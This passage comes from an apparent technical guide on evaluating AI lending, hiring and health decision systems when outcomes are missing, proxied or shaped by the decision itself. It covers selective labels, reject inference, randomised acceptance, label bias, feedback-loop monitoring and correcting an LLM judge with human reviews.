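Both estimates are wrong if the officers noticed something they didn't record. If they turned down applicants who seemed evasive about their income, the 1,500 rejected applicants might have had a 25% risk of default. The true total would then be 450 defaults, not 300. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that manually rejects people with a court judgment for debt, although its scoring model doesn't use that information.

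The lender's AI system has the opposite problem. Officers follow every recommendation, and the lender has saved all the data behind each one, so unrecorded impressions don't affect the decisions. But the system never approves applicants above its threshold, so there are no borrowers in that group whose outcomes could be weighted to stand in for the missing ones. Chang and Wiens note that sharp rules for deciding whom to test cause the same difficulty in medicine. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when there are no unrecorded factors.

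A model can estimate risk for rejected applicants by extending the pattern it found among borrowers. But accuracy on borrowers with predicted risks of 2% to 7% doesn't show that a prediction of 20% is accurate. Loans made under an earlier, looser policy would help, provided the lender knows exactly what that policy was and applicants haven't changed much since.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

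People who decide similar cases often differ in how strict they are. If cases are assigned at random, a lenient person's approvals reveal outcomes that would be missing if a strict person had decided. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare algorithms with judges, in a method they called contraction.

Suppose the lender once assigned applications at random to two teams of loan officers, 5,000 to each. Team A approved 3,500 applicants, of whom 280 defaulted. Team B approved 2,500, of whom 150 defaulted. To compare the AI with Team B, the lender starts with Team A's 3,500 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows. It scores them with the AI and removes the 1,000 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 2,500, the same number as Team B approved. If 100 of those 2,500 defaulted, the AI's selection had 50 fewer defaults than Team B's. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if defaults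 are independent.

The method can't assess a policy that approves more than 70% of applicants, because even Team A rejected the other 30%. It also tests Team A and the AI together. Team A had already rejected 1,500 applicants, some of whom the AI might have approved, so the AI could do better or worse on its own.

The best-known results come from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City arrests to predict who would fail to appear in court. In one simulation, following the algorithm's ranking cut these failures by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants jailed. In another, it cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Both simulations used past decisions, and no court had tried the policy. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*,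 D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on the rules of thumb that researchers use for such comparisons.

Team A approved 1,000 more people than Team B and had 130 more defaults. If Team A would have approved everyone Team B approved, then 13% of the applicants whom only Team A approved defaulted. That is above the break-even point of 7.5%, so Team A lost about $440 on each of them, on average.

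This calculation uses the team as an instrumental variable, something that changes who gets approved but is otherwise unrelated to who would default. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out three conditions. The decision-makers must differ in whom they approve, the assignment of applicants to them must be unrelated to unrecorded factors and to the true outcome, and that assignment must affect the recorded outcome only through approval. If Team A handled the wealthier branches, or chased late payments harder, the comparison would be invalid.

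Even when applicants are assigned fairly, a lenient loan officer may not approve everyone a strict one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three hypothetical judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable, 59%, does so for 95% of negligent people and only 5% of careful ones. The judge with the lowest rate, 51%, finds 55% of negligent people liable and 45% of careful ones. The first judge is better at telling the two groups apart, not simply stricter. Loan officers can differ in skill in the same way, and then the extra defaults under a lenient officer can't be attributed to one clear group of extra borrowers.

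Chen and colleagues show that the three conditions aren't enough to conclude that 13% is also the default rate for all applicants. They add a condition on unrecorded factors. In effect, among applicants with the same recorded features, those whose approval depends most on which team they get must not be systematically safer or riskier than the others. They consider this condition often implausible in practice. It would usually fail for loans, since borderline applicants are probably riskier than those both teams approve and safer than those both teams reject.

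### Bounds that allow for unrecorded factors

An honest alternative is to report a range. If Team A's 5,000 applications are a random half of the total, at least 280 of them (5.6%) would have defaulted if approved. Adding all 1,500 rejected applicants gives an upper limit of 35.6%. Team B's records give a wider range, 3% to 53%, and add nothing here. They would help if Team B were more lenient towards, say, self-employed people, because the lender could calculate a range for each kind of applicant and use the more informative team each time. If Z is the team, the range for applicants with features x runs from

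the highest value across teams of P(approved and defaulted | x, Z)

to

the lowest value across teams of 1 − P(approved and repaid | x, Z).

Chen and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range without a further assumption. They also trained models to do well in the worst case within it. Their test used 10,459 approved home loan applications with known outcomes, ten simulated loan officers and an artificial unrecorded factor. The worst-case models beat models trained only on the visible outcomes, and their advantage grew as the unrecorded factor became more important. In a simulation where an exact answer could correctly be assumed, they even beat models trained on that assumption. This may be because the exact formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. Because the officers and the unrecorded factor were invented, the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much a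 real bank would benefit.

The current lender has only one decision-maker, its AI system, but weaker assumptions can still narrow the original range of 3% to 43%. If the system does better than chance, the rejected applicants are riskier than the approved ones, so at least 5% of all applicants would default. The lender might also predict a 20% risk for the rejected group from recorded features and allow the true figure to differ by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. That gives 13% to 30% for rejected applicants and 8.3% to 15% for all applicants. This factor is a judgment, and the lender should publish it with the result.

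A wide range can be good enough for a decision. Every value from 13% to 30% is above the 7.5% threshold, so rejecting the group as a whole makes sense. The group may still include applicants whose predicted risk is just above the threshold but whose true risk is below it, and the lender would need to examine them separately.

### Reject inference

Credit analysts have long filled in the missing outcomes with informed guesses, a practice called reject inference. In the simplest version, hard cutoff augmentation, the lender trains a model on borrowers and uses it to score the rejected applicants' risk of default. It labels those above some score as defaulters and the others as repayers, then trains a new model on everyone. The second model therefore learns partly from the first one's guesses. If the first model wrongly treats seasonal workers as risky, the invented labels will repeat that mistake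 in the second model's training data.

Another version, parcelling, divides rejected applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band. An analyst who sees 6% of borrowers in a band default might assume 9% for rejected applicants in the same band, because officers presumably had good reason to reject them. This can correct for unrecorded factors, but only if the analyst chooses the right adjustment. When a lender applies a score threshold strictly, the rejected applicants' bands contain no borrowers, so the analyst has even less evidence for choosing a rate.

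In theory, too, reject inference should help little. When recorded features fully explain past decisions, a model such as logistic regression can learn the right relationship from borrowers alone, as long as its formula is correct. When they don't, the borrowers' data contain no direct information about the unrecorded factors.

Most studies of reject inference tested it on held-out borrowers, which Kozodoi and colleagues consider inappropriate and misleading. They instead used rare data, repayment records from a trial in which a lender approved applicants at random, and found that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve a model's predictions. This verdict is more credible than praise would have been, because they were proposing a new version of the method themselves. They also found that removing a little of the bias could help a lot, but trying to remove all of it made predictions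 less accurate.

They had more success evaluating models than training them. Their method starts with a prior belief about how likely each rejected applicant is to default. It then simulates an outcome for each, calculates the AUC or another measure for all applicants, and repeats this many times. Using the method to choose how many applicants to approve raised estimated profit by about 8%. The result depends on prior beliefs that a lender can't check against its borrowers' records, and a lender with a different rejection policy might see a smaller gain.

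### Approving some rejected applicants at random

The most reliable way to find out whether rejected applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. Under randomised acceptance, the lender approves a small random share of the people its system would reject. If it approves 1% of 4,000 rejections each month, it makes 480 such loans a year. At a default rate of 20%, about 96 borrowers default and the margin of error is

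1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 480) = 3.6 percentage points.

Each of these borrowers counts as 100 rejected applicants in estimates for the full population. An estimate of 20% with this margin would put the overall default rate between about 9.6% and 12.4%, compared with the original range of 3% to 43%. The lender needs a year to issue the loans and another year for the last of them to mature.

Each loan loses an average of $1,000 ($600 − $8,000 × 0.2 = −$1,000), so the programme costs $480,000 a year, about 3% of the lender's annual profit of $14.4 million.

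Not knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid could cost the lender much more. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants rejected each month have an average predicted risk of 9% but a true risk of 5%. The lender could earn $200 on each of them, or $2.4 million a year. But approving a uniform 1% of rejected applicants would produce only 120 loans a year to this group. The lender would expect about 11 defaults and see about six, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

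It makes sense to approve more of the otherwise rejected applicants near the threshold, where the lender's expected loss is small and the outcomes could change the policy, and fewer of those who are very likely to default.

| Average predicted risk | Rejected per month | Loans a year at 1% each | Margin | Varied chance | Loans a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1,000 | 120 | 5.1 points | 5% | 600 | 2.3 points |
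| 18% | 2,000 | 240 | 4.9 points | 1% | 240 | 4.9 points |
| 35% | 1,000 | 120 | 8.5 points | 0.25% | 30 | 17.1 points |

If the predictions are right, the expected cost falls from $480,000 to about $340,000, even though the lender makes 870 loans instead of 480. Expected defaults rise from 96 to about 108, which matters if the lender cares about harm to borrowers as well as its own losses. The lender would now expect 54 defaults in the 9% group. If the true risk were 5%, it would see about 30, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap if defaults are independent. Inverse-probability weighting, with weights of 20, 100 and 400 for the three groups, keeps the estimate for all rejected applicants correct, but the margin of error grows from about 3.5 percentage points to 4.9.

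The lender should make the random draw by computer after the system has recommended rejection, and store each applicant's chance of approval. If an officer could veto the worst-looking cases, the sample would no longer be random. Collections staff shouldn't know which loans came from the draw, because they might chase those borrowers sooner. The loans should have normal terms. A smaller loan limits the loss but is easier to repay, and a higher interest rate may itself cause defaults.

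### Fairness and the law

Random approval harms some people. Out of 480 borrowers, 384 get and repay a loan that the lender would otherwise have refused. The other 96 end up with a default on their record, and some will also have gone without necessities to make earlier payments. They agreed to the loan, but the lender had reason to think it might go badly. Two applicants with identical files can also get different answers, which the lender would have to justify to the one it rejected.

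But the system also rejects creditworthy people month after month. They don't appear in default statistics, so the lender may never notice if most of them belong to one group. A small test with a fixed end date, clear limits on loan size and lenient treatment of borrowers who fall behind seems easier to defend than an open-ended lottery or no checking at all. The chance of approval can depend on predicted risk but shouldn't depend on characteristics such as race or sex.

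The law may prevent a lender from including some rejected applicants in the test. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, permits a loan only if the creditworthiness assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. American mortgage lenders must determine, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay. A lender covered by either rule should take legal advice and exclude anyone who fails a required affordability check. If that removes 1,000 of the 4,000 rejected applicants, their default rate stays unknown, and the range of possible default rates for all applicants remains ten percentage points wide even if the lender learns the outcomes for the other 3,000.

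### What lenders and theorists have found

A few lenders have taken the risk of granting loans without screening applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans. The company accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047 through its usual process, and granted another 1,967 loans without any scoring. The default rate on the unscored loans was 1.7 times that of the accepted applicants. If the unscored borrowers came from the same pool as the scored applicants, the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a little over three times the rate of the accepted ones. The company's scoring therefore separated better risks from worse ones, though the comparison doesn't show whether it set its threshold in the right place.

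Kozodoi and colleagues found only one earlier group (Banasik, Crook and a colleague) that had tested reject inference on similar data. The evidence on how rejected applicants behave therefore comes from very few lenders, and the results may not hold for larger loans or other countries.

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) asks how long a lender should keep experimenting. In his simplified model, all applicants look alike and the lender learns their repayment rate only by lending. A lender that values future profit somewhat less than present profit should start with a standard more lenient than break-even and tighten it as results come in. Once the results are bad enough, it should stop lending to that group for good. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should never reduce the chance of approval to zero. Real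 applicants differ and economies change, which strengthens the case for continuing a small test, but Wei's model doesn't specify how small it should be.

### Exploration and range restriction in hiring

An employer can experiment more cheaply than a lender because it can interview people its screeners would have turned down, as in Cowgill's experiment, without having to hire them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used data from a large American company's recruitment of professional staff to examine a more deliberate approach, an algorithm that gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was uncertain, such as those from backgrounds the firm had rarely interviewed. Their estimates suggest that the algorithm's interviewees would have been more diverse than those the firm's recruiters chose and more likely to be hired. A standard algorithm trained only on past results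 also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

The company didn't use either algorithm to choose interviewees, so Li and colleagues had to estimate results for people it had never interviewed. One of their methods relied on differences in leniency between screeners, as in the bail research. They also measured quality by whether interviewers approved of a candidate, not by how well the person later did the job.

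Psychologists who study hiring have an older correction for missing outcomes. They usually measure a test's value by the correlation between test scores and job performance. If an employer hires only people with high scores, the scores of those it hires lie close together and the correlation shrinks. Psychologists call this range restriction. The standard correction is

corrected r = ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²),

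where r is the correlation among people hired and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among people hired. If the two standard deviations are 10 and 5, u is 2, and a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.38.

The formula assumes that the employer selected on the test score alone, that performance rises with the score in a straight line, and that it varies equally around that line at every score. In effect, the employer extends the line down to applicants it never hired. If performance drops sharply or levels off at scores lower than those of anyone hired, the employer can't detect this from data on its employees.

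In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers had applied the correction far too widely. Many studies of hiring tests use current employees, whom the employer hired by some other method, so their scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores. If the standard deviations in the example were 10 and 9.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.21, not 0.38. Large reviews had estimated u from studies in which employers did select on the test, then applied that estimate to all studies. After removing what they considered unjustified corrections, Sackett and colleagues put the average correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.31, compared with the long-cited figure of 0.51.

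In 2023, Oh, Le and Roth replied that employers can restrict the range indirectly, since an interview may favour people who would also have done well on the test. Leaving out the correction would then make tests look less useful than they are. Sackett and colleagues answered that the effect is large only if the earlier selection method was both strict and closely related to the test. An employer that saves every applicant's scores can calculate its own u instead of borrowing one from other studies, though it still has to assume that the line continues below its cutoff.

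### Models that learn from their own selections

Missing outcomes do more damage when the lender retrains its model, because each version determines which outcomes the next one learns from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted applicants can take the model as far from the right one as its settings allow. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the first model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. The training data then contains only repayments by people with that feature, so each retraining strengthens the link the model draws between the feature and repayment. With everyone's outcomes, the model would have learned that the feature is irrelevant.

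Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that uses real outcomes for accepted applicants and assumes something close to the worst case, within stated limits, for rejected ones. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method stayed closer to a model with access to every outcome than the alternatives did, including training on accepted applicants alone. In the main test, they gave the method information on how sharply the chance of repayment could change with credit score. A real lender with a fixed threshold can't learn this from its borrowers. In an additional test, they estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

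Selection can make a model rank people in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The models predicted which patients would need a stent or bypass operation after catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries that all the training patients had undergone. Among catheterised patients, the AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. In 65,854 emergency visits where patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUC for predicting death or another major heart problem within 30 days was between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk. Some drop was likely because the two groups had different outcome measures, but that difference alone doesn't readily explain a reversal.

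Schubert and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from how doctors choose patients for catheterisation. Doctors rarely order it for someone with a normal ECG unless symptoms or blood tests are alarming. The tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually ill, and the model learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. Something similar could happen to a lender whose officers approved applicants without a credit history only if the branch manager knew them well. Those borrowers would repay reliably, and a model trained on them might rate applicants higher for having no credit history.

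Performance among untested patients depended heavily on which outcome the model was trained to detect. Models trained to detect three types of heart attack, two of which usually show up clearly on an ECG, had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, so it usually ranked patients with the condition below those without it. In simulations, weighting patients by the chance of testing implied by the ECG alone didn't prevent this reversal, but weighting them by their true chance of testing, which also depended on information the model wasn't given, prevented it. Hospitals rarely know the true chance, but a lender knows it for every applicant it approves at random.

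## Outcomes that misrepresent performance

Outcome data can be timely and complete but still be a poor measure of what the decision was meant to achieve. The organisation may have recorded the wrong thing, or recorded the right thing more strictly for some people than for others. Its decision may also have changed the outcome.

### Health costs in place of illness

A proxy outcome is a recorded quantity that stands in for the result that matters. One well-known failure of a proxy comes from American healthcare, where hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the commercial software that one large hospital used to choose patients for such a programme, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The programme was for people with the greatest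 health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

The software predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they faced more barriers to getting care and doctors treated them differently. The software therefore rated them as healthier than equally sick White patients. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

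Diagnoses might understate illness, as costs do, because people who see a doctor less often have fewer conditions on record. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated as highest risk.

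| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three on accuracy alone, yet the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first to the last.

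Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients and could see additional information in the patients' records, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

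The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it tried an outcome that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, to either stop using the algorithm or show that it didn't discriminate, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied, correctly, that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", but this didn't answer the criticism.

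In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) recommend writing down the variable an algorithm should predict (the ideal target) next to the one it actually predicts. They report that a mismatch between the two was the most common source of bias they found in their work with dozens of organisations. No automated check reveals this mismatch, because a model can predict the wrong variable perfectly.

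The lender's outcome, repayment, is also a proxy. A borrower who repays by falling behind on rent counts as a success. That may be acceptable if the lender only wants to forecast its losses, but repayment records can't show whether its loans leave borrowers better off.

### Supervisor ratings and length of employment

Supervisor ratings are a common proxy in hiring. Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect them, so a model that predicts ratings accurately will reproduce those biases. Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. If call-centre supervisors rate people by calls per hour, the AI will look successful when it selects people who hang up before solving the customer's problem.

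Length of employment is harder to manipulate, but it depends on much besides performance. Suppose 80% of hires who live near a warehouse stay for a year, compared with 60% of those who live an hour away, and both groups do the job equally well. A model that predicts who will stay will rank local applicants higher. If training is expensive, that may be what the employer wants. But if the employer uses length of employment to measure ability, it will reject good workers because they live far away, and where neighbourhoods are segregated it may reject many more from one ethnic group.

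New hires also leave because of the employer. If one manager drives away 40% of new staff, the AI will seem to choose badly for that team. Before blaming the AI, the employer should compare departures across managers whose hires had similar scores.

### When recording differs between groups

Even a suitable outcome can mislead if an organisation records it more strictly for some people. Suppose an employer hires 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 20% of each group perform poorly. Supervisors catch 90% of the poor performers in both groups. They also wrongly mark down 5% of the good performers in group A and 15% in group B.

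| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performers | 200 | 200 |
| Poor performers marked as poor | 180 | 180 |
| Good performers marked as poor | 40 | 120 |
| Recorded as poor | 220 (22%) | 300 (30%) |

A model that correctly predicts a 20% risk for each group now seems to underestimate the risk by two percentage points in group A and ten in group B. The gap in group B is almost eight standard deviations, so any standard calibration test will reject the model. Hiring another 10,000 people would only make this mistaken rejection more certain.

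Retraining the model on the ratings, though a natural response, makes matters worse. The new model would predict 22% and 30% and pass the same test. If the employer rejected anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, an applicant from group B with an average score would not get the job because of the supervisors' mistakes.

The employer can also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction for reviewer error to supervisors. If r is the share of poor performers whom supervisors catch and f is the share of good performers they wrongly mark down, the corrected rate for group B is (30% − 15%) / (90% − 15%), or 20%. The correction works only if the employer has separate values of r and f for each group. If it used group A's f of 5% for group B, it would calculate that 29.4% of group B perform poorly. The employer can't tell from the ratings alone which answer is right, because a true rate of 29.4% with f at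 5% would also produce 300 bad ratings.

Uneven recording can also hide a model's failure. If one of the lender's branches rolls half of its bad loans into new ones, its recorded default rate will be half the true rate, and a model that badly underestimates risk there may look accurate.

More data about each person can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show this with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighbourhood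 will give them a higher risk score. Adding neighbourhood therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

They prove that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other features held fixed, the feature is related to the proxy and to the true outcome in opposite directions. For a single feature, the proof also assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with that feature. An employer can calculate the feature's relationship with the proxy from its own records, but usually has to guess its relationship with the true outcome. Extra features still help if the errors in the record are random and unrelated to anything about the person.

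### When the decision changes the outcome

A lender's forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, so the lender charges them a higher interest rate. At the normal rate, 50 would have defaulted, but the larger payments cause another 30 to default. The lender records 80 defaults, which matches the forecast, and concludes that the model was right.

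When staff act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the outcome makes the warning look wrong. Suppose, for example, that a hospital's system warns that 200 patients are developing sepsis, and 100 of them would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 60 of those cases. The hospital would then record 40 correct warnings out of 200, or 20%, although half of the warnings were right. A hospital whose doctors ignored the same warnings would record 50%, so its system would look more than twice as accurate.

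The same happens in education. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. If a model had predicted that those extra graduates would drop out, a simple accuracy test would count each prediction as an error. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that organisations should evaluate such systems as interventions, by their effect on decisions and results as well as their predictive accuracy.

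### Defining the outcome under a specified action

To test a prediction properly, the lender has to state which action the prediction assumes. Let Y(a) be the outcome if the lender takes action a. For a borrower in difficulty, Y(0) is whether they would default if the lender left the loan unchanged, and Y(1) is whether they would default if it offered payment relief, such as smaller instalments for six months. The lender observes only one of these outcomes. A forecast of "30% risk" could refer to either, and a model trained on old records, in which some borrowers got relief, may predict a mixture of both.

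Suppose the lender uses a second model, which flags 400 existing borrowers and predicts that their default risk averages 30% if the lender does nothing. Staff give relief to 280 of them, mostly those with large loans, and 74 of the 400 default. The 120 borrowers who got no relief provide better evidence of the model's accuracy than the overall default rate of 18.5%, which makes the predicted risk seem too high but includes borrowers who got relief.

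| Loan size | Flagged | No relief | Defaults without relief | Rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 |
| Small | 200 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2 |

Of these 120 borrowers, 28 defaulted. That unweighted rate of 23% is still too low because staff helped most of the riskier borrowers. Inverse-probability weighting counts each large-loan borrower without relief ten times and each small-loan borrower without relief twice. The eight large-loan defaults then count as 80 and the 20 small-loan defaults as 40, which gives 120 expected defaults among the 400 borrowers, or 30%, as the model predicted. But two-thirds of that total comes from eight defaults, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 41%.

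The calculation needs the same two conditions as the estimates for rejected applicants. The first is conditional exchangeability, which means that recorded features explain the decision. It fails if staff offered relief to people who sounded desperate on the phone and didn't record that. The second is positivity, which means that some borrowers of every kind went without relief.

Observational data, meaning records of what staff chose to do, are therefore useful when staff respond differently to similar cases and write down their reasons. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence outcomes, similarly notes that a causal framework for monitoring models assumes the model's effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together are enough to calculate it.

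If staff follow every recommendation, positivity fails because borrowers with the same score all get the same decision, which leaves nobody to compare at that score. A good system can make this more likely, because staff have more reason to follow it. The lender can still compare borrowers just above and just below the score that triggers relief, who should be nearly alike, but this only measures the effect of relief around that score.

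### Randomising the action or withholding the recommendation

The lender could avoid guessing why staff acted as they did by running an experiment that randomly leaves 10% of flagged borrowers without relief. That would provide 480 cases a year, enough to estimate a 30% default rate to within about four percentage points. If relief halves the risk, the experiment would also cause about 72 extra defaults a year, which is a lot of harm to cause in order to check a model. The experiment is easier to justify when staff only have time to help 360 of the 400 borrowers flagged each month, because the lender can then choose by lottery who misses out.

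Alternatively, the lender could hide the model's warning from staff in a random share of cases and let them decide as they did before. This way nobody is refused help at random, and comparing default rates between the two groups shows whether the warnings prevent defaults. The comparison doesn't show whether the 30% forecast was right, because some borrowers in both groups will get relief. The result also depends on whether staff use the warnings. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the trial could show little about how good its recommendations were.

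### Comparing observational and randomised monitoring

Randomised data don't always reveal a problem sooner. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. If clinicians mostly schedule follow-up for patients with high predicted risk, high-risk predictions will seem correct less often than they should, and low-risk predictions more often.

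They compared three things a hospital could monitor, all defined for a specified treatment:

- whether the average shares of correct high-risk and low-risk predictions stay above a minimum;
- whether those shares stay above a minimum in each group of patients;
- whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group, beyond a small tolerance.

A hospital could monitor each of these with observational data or with randomised treatment, which makes six procedures. The averages are easiest to explain, but they require inverse-probability weights and therefore positivity. The check for extreme predictions compares each patient's result with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. It needs no weights, and with randomised data it needs neither condition, but an alarm may mean either that the model has got worse or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

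An earlier version of the paper, which used nausea after surgery as its example, reports simulations of these procedures. After 500 patients, the risk under one of two treatments rose for 40% of the population. Each procedure had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment performed poorly. The check for extreme predictions was most likely to detect the change, followed by the check of correct predictions in each group.

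Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected one treatment and slowed it when the change affected the other. Clinicians chose the second treatment more often than the randomised design assigned it, so the observational data included more patients whose outcomes could reveal the change. Similarly, if relief stopped working, the lender would detect it sooner from records of normal practice, in which most flagged borrowers get relief, than from an experiment that gave relief to only half of them.

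The simulated conditions favoured the observational procedures. The simulated clinicians acted only on the model's predictions, so no unrecorded reasons for their decisions could bias the results. The monitored groups also exactly matched the patients whose risk changed, which a real hospital couldn't arrange in advance. Feng and colleagues consider the check for extreme predictions reasonable with either observational or randomised data, but prefer randomised data where a hospital wants to limit the longest possible delay.

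### Checks and their blind spots

The easiest check is to compare several outcome measures. For example, an employer can see whether the people the AI rated highly also do well on output, customer complaints and length of employment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a measure called AEquity could identify the least biased of three health outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients. If the measures disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to performance, but the comparison doesn't show which. Measures can also agree because they share a fault, since ratings, bonuses and promotions often all depend on the same supervisor.

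An audit of the recording process checks the records against better evidence. In the hiring example, the employer could have a panel re-examine 100 people marked as poor in each group. The panel could expect to find about 18 mistakes in group A and 40 in group B, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It should also re-examine people marked as good, because otherwise the employer won't learn how many poor performers the supervisors missed. Sometimes an independent source can provide the better evidence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets. An audit can't recover events that left no trace. It also can't reveal a poor proxy, so the hospital's cost records could have passed any audit.

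Blind ratings help when a person's identity may influence the rating. Assessors could score 20 recorded calls or written reports from each employee without seeing the name, the supervisor's rating or the AI's score. If groups A and B then score equally well, the supervisors' ratings are the likely problem. Voices and writing styles can still reveal who someone is, and a sample of work won't show whether a person is reliable or helps colleagues. Assessors also can't detect earlier unfairness. If supervisors gave group B less training, its work may really be worse, and blind ratings will make that look like a difference in ability.

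When none of these checks settles the matter, a sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the records would have to be to change the conclusion. For group B's recorded rate of 30%, with supervisors catching 90% of poor performers:

| Good performers wrongly marked down | Implied rate of poor performance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29.4% |
| 10% | 25.0% |
| 15% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 14.3% |

The apparent difference between the groups disappears if supervisors wrongly mark down 15% of group B's good performers, so the employer has to judge whether that is plausible. The lender can test the effect of unrecorded reasons for relief in the same way. If the 280 borrowers who got relief would have defaulted without it between two-thirds and 1.5 times as often as the calculation assumed, the true risk is between about 22% and 42%, before allowing for chance. The analysis doesn't show where in that range the true risk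 lies, and it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

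## Combining human reviews, machine judgments and outcomes

People review only 500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions, and repayment records arrive a year later and cover only the 6,000 approvals. A machine judge is a second model that can assess all 10,000 decisions within hours, cheaply but imperfectly. It might be a language model that reads each application alongside the credit policy and flags recommendations that seem to break it. The flags aren't reliable enough to report on their own, but the lender can use the 500 reviews to correct them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct.

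### Correcting the judge with a review sample

Suppose the judge catches 80% of the month's 410 decision errors and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,590 correct decisions. That makes 328 correct flags and about 288 false ones, so the judge's flags give an error rate of 6.2% when the true rate is 4.1%. More data can't fix this, because the judge has already assessed every decision.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, add the judge's average over all decisions to the average gap between human and judge on the reviewed ones:

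θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − fᵢ).

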